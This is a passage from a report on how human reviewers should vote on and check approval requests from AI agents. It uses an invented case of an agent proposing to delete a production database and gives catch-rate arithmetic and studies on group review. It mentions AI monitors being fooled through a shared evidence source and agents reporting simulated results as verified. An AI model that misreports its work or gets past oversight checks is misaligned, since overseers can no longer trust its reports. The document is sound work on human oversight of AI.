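More recent work gives no reason to expect explanations to help in general. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The experiments tested ways to improve this, including explanations. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so experienced engineers may respond differently.

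Helping people check an agent's work can also make them overconfident. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence.

In the 02:40 request, the explanation "The standby is fully up to date" saves the engineer no work. A more useful version would give the time of the newest order on each database and a link that reruns the query. The engineer could then check the claim in seconds without relying on the agent's wording.

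### Checks that could prove the request wrong

Easy checking is useful only if people run the right check. *Looks Fine to Me* studied this with 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

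Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Missing evidence explains most of these failures, but not all of them:

| What happened in the 43 failures | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only generic checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
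| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Generic checks therefore account for about half of the failures. Better checks would not have helped the five people who had the evidence but misread it, although a second reader might have.

One task shows the difference between a generic check and a useful one. The program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge would pass. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero but the program would show the full charge.

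A good check is one that a harmful request would probably fail. Let *p* be the chance of harm before the check, *a* the chance that a harmful request passes it, and *b* the chance that a harmless request passes it. After a pass, the chance of harm is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the reviewers put the chance that the deletion is harmful at 10%, and that a harmless request passes any check. A harmful deletion might pass a generic check, such as asking whether the standby is running, 95% of the time, so a pass lowers the chance of harm only to about 9.5%. If the reviewers instead compare the newest orders on the two databases, a harmful deletion might pass only 5% of the time, and a pass would lower the chance of harm from 10% to about 0.6%. If approving a harmful deletion is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the reviewers should refuse whenever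 the chance of harm is above 1%, so they should still refuse after the generic check but could approve after the comparison.

Before running a check, reviewers can ask what result would make them refuse the action. If no result would, the check is not worth the time. The evidence field of the request can include one check that could lead to a refusal, but reviewers should think of another themselves, because an agent that has overlooked a danger is unlikely to suggest the check that would reveal it.

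People may be able to learn to do this. After participants saw how their first three programs had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the requirements. The change in what they checked could be due to chance, and the participants also had more practice by then. Writing and repairing a short program differs from approving an action, so the study is only indirect evidence about approval requests.

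### Giving reviewers different sources

A *shared blind spot* is a cause that makes all reviewers miss the same danger, such as a false sentence in a summary they all read. It can make three approvals little safer than one. In the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, several people relied on a misleading display when they approved a transaction.

An agent's summary is especially likely to leave out evidence against its own plan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent noticed the problem and carried on. One noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An AI model labelled the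 runs and no human checked its accuracy, so the exact numbers are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a reviewer who opens the record will often find a warning that the summary omits.

Wang and colleagues also cite Luca Zanolini's 2026 study of AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. Human reviewers who all rely on a single source have the same weakness.

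A review group can reduce the problem by giving each member a different source to check. Everyone still reads the whole request, and each person reports what they saw ("the newest order on the original is from 02:21") as well as whether they approve. The sources must be independent. A dashboard and an agent's summary may both draw on the same faulty sensor, and then checking both adds nothing. Dividing the work also leaves only one person checking each source, so a second person should, if there is time, repeat the check for the fact on which an irreversible action depends.

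In the invented example, the database engineer queries both databases directly and compares their newest orders. The security engineer reads the log of the agent's commands to find when deletion became part of the plan and whether any outside text might have prompted it. The security engineer also asks whether the original database holds evidence of what went wrong. The incident lead gets the disk reading directly from the monitoring system, not through the agent, and works out whether 03:10 is a real deadline. If the original holds orders up to 02:21 and the standby stops at 01:34, the deletion would destroy 47 minutes of customers' orders.

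## How many reviewers, and what vote

Reviewers who have seen good evidence may still disagree, so a group needs a rule that turns their answers into one decision. Under a *veto rule*, any one reviewer can block the action. Under a majority rule, the action goes ahead if more than half approve. The rule can matter more than the number of reviewers. If each person misses most dangers, three people who decide by majority do worse than one person alone.

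### Catch rates for a group

Suppose each of *n* reviewers catches a harmful action with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, so that one person's miss makes another's no more likely. Each reviewer misses the danger with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A veto rule lets a harmful action through only when everyone misses it, so the group's catch rate is

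1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A majority rule blocks the action only if at least *m* reviewers refuse, where *m* is the smallest whole number above half of *n* (an odd *n* avoids ties). The chance that exactly *k* of them refuse is C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* from *m* to *n* gives the catch rate. For three reviewers it comes to

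3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

Both formulas also work for wrongful refusals, with *p* standing for the chance that one reviewer blocks a harmless action.

| Who must approve | Catch rate if each reviewer catches 13.6% | Catch rate if each reviewer catches 80% | Wrongful refusals if each reviewer blocks 5% of harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.6% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Both of two (veto) | 25.4% | 96.0% | 9.8% |
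| All of three (veto) | 35.5% | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Two of three (majority) | 5.0% | 89.6% | 0.7% |

The 13.6% is the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who each decided alone. The 80% and the 5% are invented figures for a careful reviewer.

With testers like Anthropic's, a majority vote among three people would catch about one dangerous command in 20, because two of them would have to notice what each usually misses. If each reviewer has a chance *p* of being right, a majority of three improves on that chance by *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive only when *p* is above one half. This is the three-person case of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. When voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group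 grows. That chance instead falls toward zero if each voter is wrong more often than not.

The theorem should be applied to how often each reviewer is right about harmful requests, which an organisation can learn only by testing. Overall accuracy can be misleading. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Applying the theorem to that figure would seem to support a majority vote, but a majority of such reviewers would never catch a harmful request.

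Requiring a fixed number of approvals makes review weaker as more people are asked, because each extra reviewer is another person who might miss the problem and approve. Software teams often require one or two approvals before they merge a pull request. Suppose a team requires two and sends the request to five people, each with a catch rate of 80%. The team blocks a harmful action only when at least four of them refuse, which happens 73.7% of the time, less often than if it had asked one person. The team can avoid this by naming the two reviewers beforehand, or by letting any single refusal block the action.

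### Shared blind spots

The table assumes independent mistakes, but reviewers who rely on the same false reading will make the same mistake together. Let *c* be the probability that a shared blind spot hides the danger from everyone. If each reviewer still catches a share *p* of all harmful actions, they must catch a larger share, *q* = *p*/(1 − *c*), of the ones they are able to see. Under a veto rule the group's catch rate is then

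(1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

With *p* at 80% and *c* at 15%, *q* is about 94%. Two reviewers catch 84.7% of dangers, instead of the 96% they would catch if they were independent, and three catch just under 85%. No number of reviewers can exceed 85%, because they all miss the other 15%. Reducing the blind spot raises the catch rate far more than adding more reviewers. If *c* fell to 5% and each person's own catch rate stayed at 80%, two reviewers would catch 92.6%.

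A blind spot also reduces the advantage of a veto over a majority vote. With these figures, three reviewers catch 85.0% of harmful actions under a veto and 84.2% under a majority vote. If wrongful refusals are independent, the veto still blocks 14.3% of harmless actions, while the majority vote blocks only 0.7%.

Real dangers vary in how hard they are to see and do not divide neatly into visible and invisible ones. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, the classifier also blocked all but six of the 143 commands that the testers caught. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier refused would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, instead of the classifier's 937, and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

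If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16, for a combined catch rate of 90.5%. They caught six, or about 5%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, though six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Whether one refusal is enough to block a command matters much more here than how much the tester's and classifier's refusals overlap. If a tester's approval had been enough to overrule the classifier, only the 137 commands that both refused would have stayed blocked, a catch rate of 13.0%. People would probably take more care after a warning, so the real figure might be higher. Still, an organisation that uses a classifier alongside human reviewers should give it a veto that a routine click cannot override.

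### Less effort when someone else is checking

A second reviewer also helps less if both people put in less effort than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Under a veto rule, two reviewers do no better than one if each person's catch rate falls from *p* to 1 − √(1 − *p*). If each would catch 80% alone, the break-even rate is about 55%.

The experiments on this question come from simulated factories, aircraft and inspection lines, not from reviews of AI agents. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check the automation's diagnoses against the raw data, and they had 144 chances to do so. People working alone made 112 full checks on average, while those who believed a partner was also checking made 85. Two partners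 together covered 125 of the 144, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not how many failures they caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both, in two experiments with a similar mix of tasks. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. Teammates who instead expected feedback on their own performance each did about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures than individuals did. A review group could create the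 same expectation by recording each person's verdict by name and telling them later how they did.

A flight simulation experiment had similar results. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compares 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone. It appears to describe an experiment that she and her colleagues published in 2000. The participants were all students, and an automated aid told them when to respond to events on the screen. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants overlooked 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

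However, the two crew members in Skitka's experiment did not vote independently. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. Training helped more than having a second crew member did. Participants who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed 2.59 of the wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The extra training did not help them notice the unannounced events. A "Verify" reminder next to each instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

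People may also pay less attention when the first checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others checked boards that a robot appeared to have already inspected and marked, as is common in industry. The robot's inspection was staged. Its marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it left five defects unmarked. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

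Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took about the same time and rated their effort equally high. Cymek and her co-authors suggest that the students who followed the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. If so, the time a reviewer spends on a request is a poor sign of how well they checked it, especially after a classifier has already passed it. The study was small, though, and none of the participants inspected circuit boards for a living.

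### Where a second reader does help

People don't always put in less effort when they share a task. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to find the letter E in noisy images that imitated mammograms. One image in ten contained the letter. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, neither member of a pair saw what the other had marked. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two solo inspectors combined would have found about 64%, so the pairs lost nothing through reduced effort. Pairs also made more false alarms than people working alone, 3.0 per 320 images against 1.6.

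In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds. When the partner's marks stopped appearing in the last part of the session, second inspectors found about as many targets as people who had worked alone throughout, and pairs again found about twice as many as individuals.

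The results probably differ because Cymek's inspectors had only one task. In the chemical plant, people had two other tasks competing for their attention, and having a partner gave them an excuse to neglect the monitoring. Cymek offers this explanation but did not test it. It suggests that reviewers should stop other work while they judge a request. That is hard during an outage, when the same people are trying to repair the system.

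In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read the same images. Cymek reports mixed evidence on whether this helps. Some studies found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, another found no difference, and in another the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. In one comparison, second readers who did not know the first reader's result did marginally better than those who did, but again with slightly more false alarms.

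False alarms matter so much because only three to five women in every thousand screened have cancer. Harmful requests from AI agents may be about as rare. Suppose four requests in a thousand are harmful, and each reviewer, like the hypothetical one in the table, catches 80% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones. One reviewer catches 3.2 of the four harmful actions and blocks 50 harmless ones. Two reviewers, each with a veto, catch 3.8 and block 97. Catching the extra 0.6 harmful actions justifies blocking 47 more harmless ones when the requests are to delete production databases, but not when they are to restart servers.

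### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long used a rule that resembles two-person approval. For some high-risk medicines, two nurses must verify the patient and the drug before either gives it. There is little evidence that this prevents errors.

A classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. That is about 29% fewer, but only one error avoided in roughly 1,160 medicines, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of past errors in public and private hospitals, linked double-checking to lower odds of errors that were possibly or probably harmful. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial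 doses in Intensive Care Units*, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk that a patient missed a dose. Neither of these last two studies assigned patients to a type of check, so wards that double-check may also have been more careful in other ways.

*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes an Australian hospital that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four administration errors in the seven months after the change, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. These reports are too few to rule out a large increase or decrease in errors.

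A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues is the most frequently cited summary here, but later papers describe the evidence on double-checking differently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* says Koyama found that double-checking is not effective, and suggests that studies may have failed to define it or to record whether nurses followed the procedure. The intensive-care study cites a review that concluded, more cautiously, that there is not enough evidence to say whether two checks lead to fewer errors than one. The cautious conclusion is easier to defend, because a study cannot show that double-checking fails if the nurses skipped the double-checks.

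Nurses often skip some or all of a double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 exercise in a simulated hospital room, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons. Some nurses also saw little risk in skipping the check. According to the review, a signature for a completed double-check does not mean that the second nurse checked independently, since one nurse may only confirm what the other has read out.

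Software can block an action until two people approve it, but their clicks don't show whether the second person opened the evidence or trusted the first. Asking each reviewer to enter a fact from the source they checked, such as the time of the newest order in a database, helps because people cannot supply it without looking.

### Using an arbiter for split votes

A group can reduce wrongful refusals by bringing in an *arbiter*, a third person who decides only when two reviewers disagree. The group blocks an action if both reviewers refuse it, or if they split and the arbiter refuses. If the arbiter catches a share *a* of harmful actions, the catch rate is

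*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*.

If the arbiter is as good as the two reviewers and makes independent mistakes, the three of them catch the same share of harmful requests as a three-person majority vote, which is 89.6% when each person catches 80%. But the arbiter has much less to read than a third voter would. In the example of a thousand requests with four harmful ones, the two reviewers would disagree on about 96, so the arbiter would skip more than nine requests in ten.

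| Rule | Harmful actions caught, out of 4 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 996 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.2 | 50 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 3.8 | 97 |
| Two reviewers and an arbiter | 3.6 | 7 |

With capable reviewers, an arbiter does better than one person on both counts. But even a perfect arbiter cannot raise the catch rate above that of two reviewers who can each veto an action, because nobody consults the arbiter about harmful actions that both reviewers approve. An arbiter also works badly with weak reviewers. If three people each catch 13.6% of harmful actions, the group catches only 5.0%, the same as with a majority vote.

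The arbiter should treat the disagreement itself as a warning, rather than start afresh as though nobody had objected. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of harmful actions and block 5% of harmless ones will split over 32% of harmful actions but only 9.5% of harmless ones. If an action had a 10% chance of being harmful before review, a split raises that chance to about 27%.

### Choosing a rule

With three reviewers, a veto and a majority vote give different results only when exactly one person refuses. The choice between them therefore depends on how likely the action is to be harmful at that point. With the same careful reviewers and a 10% chance of harm beforehand, a lone refusal occurs for 9.6% of harmful actions and 13.5% of harmless ones. The chance of harm is then

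(0.1 × 0.096) / (0.1 × 0.096 + 0.9 × 0.135) ≈ 7.3%.

This chance of harm is slightly lower than before anyone voted, because two approvals from capable people outweigh one refusal. Refusing is still the better choice if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which may well not be true for an action that people can reverse in a few minutes. If the reviewers also have the 15% blind spot from earlier, the chance of harm falls to about 0.7%, because a second reviewer would almost certainly have been alarmed by a visible danger.

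This reasoning assumes the reviewers are interchangeable, so it fails when the one who refuses has seen something the others have not. Suppose only the security engineer has read the agent's command log. The other two approvals then provide no evidence about what is in it. If each reviewer is the only one able to see a particular kind of danger, a majority vote lets all three kinds through, however skilled the reviewers are. Giving reviewers different sources to check is a good way to reduce shared blind spots, but it works only if one reviewer's finding can stop the action.

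Majority voting has a further problem when two members think alike. Of the three simulated reviewers in Turan's study, the cautious one and the compliance officer agreed much more (a kappa of 0.71) than either did with the pragmatic one (0.42 and 0.47). In a real group with that make-up, the two similar members would decide most votes. Under a veto, the strictest member has the most influence. In Turan's study, a veto would have let through at most the 45 actions that the cautious reviewer called safe, about half as many as the pragmatic reviewer alone would have passed. Reviewers can limit that influence by giving a specific reason for each refusal and stating what evidence would change their mind.

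The following rule draws on the arithmetic and the experiments, but nobody has tested it on groups reviewing AI agents:

1. If the action is irreversible, or the reviewers have checked different things, everyone must approve.
2. If the action is reversible, refusing it is costly and the reviewers are judging the same evidence, use two reviewers and an arbiter. Do this only when tests have shown that each of them catches well over half of harmful requests.
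3. If nobody has tested the reviewers, or they catch less than half, use a veto. Improve the evidence they see before adding more people.

Two or three reviewers are usually enough. Each extra person with a veto adds wrongful refusals and, after the first few, adds little to the catch rate. Reviewers may also put in less effort as the group grows. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which every added person makes the others about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than a single operator, but larger crews eventually do worse. A fourth reviewer makes sense if they know something the first three do not.

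The organisation should also decide in advance who the reviewers are and what happens if one drops out. If a rule requires two approvals out of three and one reviewer is unavailable, both of the others must approve. Lowering the requirement to one approval would let one person make the decision just when the group has lost the absent reviewer's knowledge.

In the invented 02:40 example, all three reviewers must approve the deletion because it is irreversible and each of them has checked something different. Under a majority rule, the security engineer and the incident lead could delete the only copy of 47 minutes of orders over the objection of the one person who had compared the databases. An arbiter would help little, since anyone the company woke at that hour would know less than the person they were overruling. The company should instead resolve a refusal by removing the reason for it,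 for example by copying the original to another disk and testing the copy. If the database engineer is too tired to vote, the company must find someone else who can compare the two databases, because the other two reviewers have not done so.

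## Separate verdicts first, then discussion

Three approvals count as three checks only if each reviewer decided independently. If the most senior reviewer says "looks fine" before the others have read the evidence, the others may agree out of haste, politeness or respect for experience. A *separate verdict* is a reviewer's own yes or no, recorded before they see anyone else's. Separate verdicts stop one person's early mistake from spreading and show later who changed their mind. But reviewers also need to talk, because each may know something the others don't.

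### One round of review

The procedure below draws partly on experiments with people who take advice from AI systems, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on approval requests.

1. *Read the facts.* Each reviewer reads the factual fields of the request and checks the source assigned to them. The agent's explanation stays closed.
2. *Record a separate verdict.* Each reviewer enters yes or no, the main reason, and an estimate of the chance that the action is harmful.
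3. *Open the agent's explanation.* Reviewers may revise their verdicts, and the software keeps both versions.
4. *Reveal the verdicts together.* Everyone sees all the names, answers and reasons at the same moment.
5. *Report findings.* Each reviewer says what they found in their own source, even if all the verdicts agree.
6. *Discuss the differences.* The group spends its time on the facts or costs that divide it.
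7. *Vote again, separately.* Anyone who changes their answer names the fact or argument that changed it.
8. *Record the result.* The record includes any dissent in the dissenter's own words.

A number in step 2 is more useful than "fairly confident" because the group can compare it with the chance of harm above which refusing is better, which was 1% for the deletion. A reviewer who writes "approve, 5% chance of harm" either thinks a mistake would be less serious than the 1% threshold implies or hasn't noticed that their own estimate favours refusal. The group can then discuss how serious a mistake would be instead of arguing about the database.

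These estimates will be rough. The group shouldn't average them, because a reviewer who has looked at the decisive evidence deserves more weight than two who haven't.

### Groups that see the AI's answer first

The most relevant experiment on groups used an older kind of system, a risk-scoring algorithm called COMPAS that several US states have used in criminal justice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Of these, 93 worked alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed. Everyone saw the algorithm's prediction before deciding.

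| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm overall | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct decision | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.45). Groups gained accuracy by following the algorithm when it was right, but they lost most of that gain by also following it when it was wrong, because it was right about only 56.7% of the defendants in the pool.

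An approval request works like advice to say yes. If review groups deferred to agents in the same way, they would block fewer harmless actions and approve more harmful ones. Participants in this experiment lost the same small bonus for either kind of error. In a real review, approving a harmful action can do far more harm than blocking a harmless one, so a group that was no less accurate than one person could still do more damage.

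Majority voting alone explains little of the extra deference. If three people each follow wrong advice 53% of the time and vote independently, their majority follows it about 54% of the time, well short of 68%. The discussions seem to have moved groups towards the algorithm.

The chat logs suggest an explanation. Every chat opened with an automatic message giving the algorithm's prediction, and many groups began by saying whether they agreed with it. Some also used it to break ties. In one group, a member thought a defendant might reoffend because car theft is a serious crime, while another predicted that he would not. Nobody discussed why they disagreed, and a third member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." If a group reviewing an agent's proposed actions breaks ties this way, it will approve every action its members can't agree on, because the proposal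 itself counts as a vote to approve.

In another group, one member opened the discussion by saying the case "could go either way" and noting that the machine predicted a new offence. A second member pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, as a juvenile. The others agreed and rejected the prediction. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups follow the AI when all their members have weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when somebody disagrees strongly. A separate verdict gives each reviewer a chance to form a strong opinion before the group starts leaning one way.

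The participants were anonymous strangers without expertise, and the task was hard. In a pilot without the algorithm, people were right only 47.5% of the time. The assignment was not fully random, because 22 of the 93 people who worked alone had first been assigned to a group that failed to form. Engineers who know each other and their own database may defer less.

### A small study with the opposite result

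Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, concluded that people rely on AI less in groups. Their participants, 46 master's students, solved 19 logic puzzles with help from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers scripted its answers, making 13 correct and 6 wrong. The first nine were correct so that participants would come to trust it.

Every participant first answered each puzzle privately and rated their confidence. Some then saw the AI's answer and made a final choice alone. Others joined groups of four. "AI-first" groups saw the AI's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. "Group-first" groups discussed it for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reconsider.

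| | Final answers correct |
|---|---|
| The AI by itself | 68.4% |
| People alone with the AI | 69.1% |
| Group-first groups | 75.0% |
| AI-first groups | 78.9% |

Groups were also less likely than individuals to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Group-first groups were the least likely to do this, but they were more likely to stick with a wrong answer when the AI was right.

The study is too small to settle which order is better. The paper describes six groups, although its statistics fit seven (three AI-first and four group-first). The four group-first groups attempted 19 puzzles each, or 76 in total, and three more correct answers would have produced a tie. AI-first groups also had twice as long to discuss the advice, so the order was not the only difference.

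In the group-first groups studied by Natali and colleagues, combining the members' private answers, weighted by confidence, gave 38 errors. A minute of discussion cut these to 32, and the AI's advice with another minute of discussion cut them to 19. These figures don't clearly support the researchers' claim that discussion with peers is the most powerful way to improve people's performance. Listening to the AI helped because it was better at these puzzles than the students were at first.

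The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why one found more deference in groups and the other found less:

- *Private answers.* Natali's participants committed to an answer before any advice or discussion, and Chiang's did not. This explanation favours separate verdicts, but neither experiment tested it.
- *Proof.* Someone who solves a logic puzzle can usually show the others why the answer is right. Nobody in a chat room can show that a stranger will reoffend.
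- *Measurement.* Chiang counted every decision that matched the algorithm, including those people would have made anyway. Natali counted only changes from a right answer to a wrong one.
- *Chance.* With six or seven groups, a few unusual students could have produced the result.

Most approval requests mix questions whose answers can be proved with questions of judgement. Checking whether two databases hold the same orders is like solving a puzzle, because one person can run a query and show everyone the result. Deciding whether customers can wait another hour takes judgement, so the group has more reason to distrust an easy agreement with the agent.

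Separate verdicts would let an organisation measure how much its reviewers defer to the AI. To calculate how often people accept advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses only cases where their first decision differed from the AI's. An organisation could similarly count how often reviewers switch from no to yes after opening the agent's explanation, and how many of those switches were mistakes.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's argument

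Better evidence for an early private decision comes from people working alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In some versions people saw its suggestion immediately. In another they chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. Two more versions made people click for the suggestion or wait for it.

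Taken together, the three versions that held back the suggestion led to less over-reliance than those that showed it at once. People still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have decided better alone. Because this result combines three designs, it does not show how much deciding first contributes. The versions that reduced over-reliance most were also the least popular, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. Reviewers may therefore resent committing early, and some may enter a careless first verdict just to open the next screen. Asking them to enter a fact from their own source makes it harder to get through carelessly.

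This method is also harder to apply to approval requests. In the meal experiment, the researchers could hide the AI's whole answer, but reviewers of an approval request have to see the proposed action. A reviewer who reads "delete the original customer database" already knows which answer the agent is seeking. Only the argument for the action can be hidden, so the benefit may be smaller than in the experiment.

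### What a colleague's verdict does to a reviewer

Seeing another person's opinion can make people more sceptical of an AI without making them more accurate. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people to judge whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's answers, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw another worker's judgement.

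Participants who saw a second opinion followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, and participants took longer to decide when the second opinions often conflicted with the AI. In a second experiment, with 516 people, the results differed little whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI model. Accuracy fell in two of the four versions.

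A third experiment let 336 people request a second opinion. Those who did followed the AI's wrong advice less often than similar people without the option, and did not reject its correct advice more often. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may also differ from those who don't.

These participants decided alone and could not question the person who gave the second opinion. Even so, the experiments suggest that when reviewers see only a list of votes, a colleague's "no" may make them doubt a harmless request as readily as a harmful one. A "no" with a reason, such as "the standby has no orders after 01:34", gives them a specific claim to check.

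Agreement among AI systems can also mislead people. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that people relied too much on advice from a panel of AI systems when the panel largely agreed. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. Small panels improved accuracy compared with one AI, but larger panels did not improve it further. If an organisation runs several automated checks on a request, it should therefore hide passing results until reviewers have recorded their first verdicts. It should not hide warnings, because they may point to evidence that a reviewer should examine at once.

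### Facts that only one person knows

Groups tend to spend discussions on what everyone already knows rather than on what only some members know. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus described this problem in 1985, arguing that discussion often strengthens people's existing preferences instead of bringing out new information.

Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that only one of three reviewers knows has a 30% chance of coming up. If all three know it, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. When someone mentions a fact that the others also know, they can confirm it, which makes it sound more important than a fact only one person has seen.

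Psychologists study this with *hidden profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice and the group can find the right one only by combining what individual members know. The 02:40 deletion has this structure. All three reviewers know that customers are locked out, that the agent says the disk is filling up and that a standby exists. These facts make the deletion look sensible, but only the database engineer has seen that the standby lacks 47 minutes of orders.

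Separate verdicts also have a weakness. Research on hidden-profile tasks has found that people's initial preferences contribute to a group's failure to find the best answer. Someone who has already written "approve" may look for reasons to defend it and give too little weight to a new fact that counts against it. Asking people to commit early could make this worse.

Separate verdicts still seem worth collecting, but reviewers should treat the first ones as provisional. This is why, in step 5, they share their findings before debating votes. They do so even when everyone agrees, because a group that discusses only its disagreements would approve a unanimous request without hearing what each member had found. For example, one reviewer might know that the last backup failed, and another that the action deletes the only other copy. Both might approve, because neither fact is alarming on its own.

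### Keeping a lone objector from giving way

A veto protects the group only if the person who refuses does not back down. If three independent reviewers each catch 80% of harmful actions, together they catch 99.2%, including 9.6% that only one reviewer refuses. If those lone objectors give way half the time without good reason, the group's catch rate falls to 94.4%.

Groups of weak reviewers lose far more of their catches. If each reviewer catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the group's catch rate falls from 35.5% to 20.3%, because only one person objects to most of the actions it catches. If lone objectors always gave way, the veto would have the same effect as a majority vote.

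A common remedy is to have the most junior person speak first, because a junior colleague who has heard the boss's opinion may agree in public while still disagreeing in private. No known experiment tests this on approval requests. Revealing all the verdicts together should achieve much of the same effect without making the junior person go first alone. In the discussion that follows, anyone who refused should explain why before the others respond.

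A group can also appoint a **devil's advocate**, a member who argues against the emerging decision. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the facts everyone knows point more strongly to the wrong answer, which is when a group most needs help. A devil's advocate may also argue half-heartedly because they don't believe what they are saying, and colleagues can dismiss a real objection as part of the role. If three reviewers have each checked a different source, asking each of them for one piece of evidence against approval is probably better than appointing a devil's advocate.

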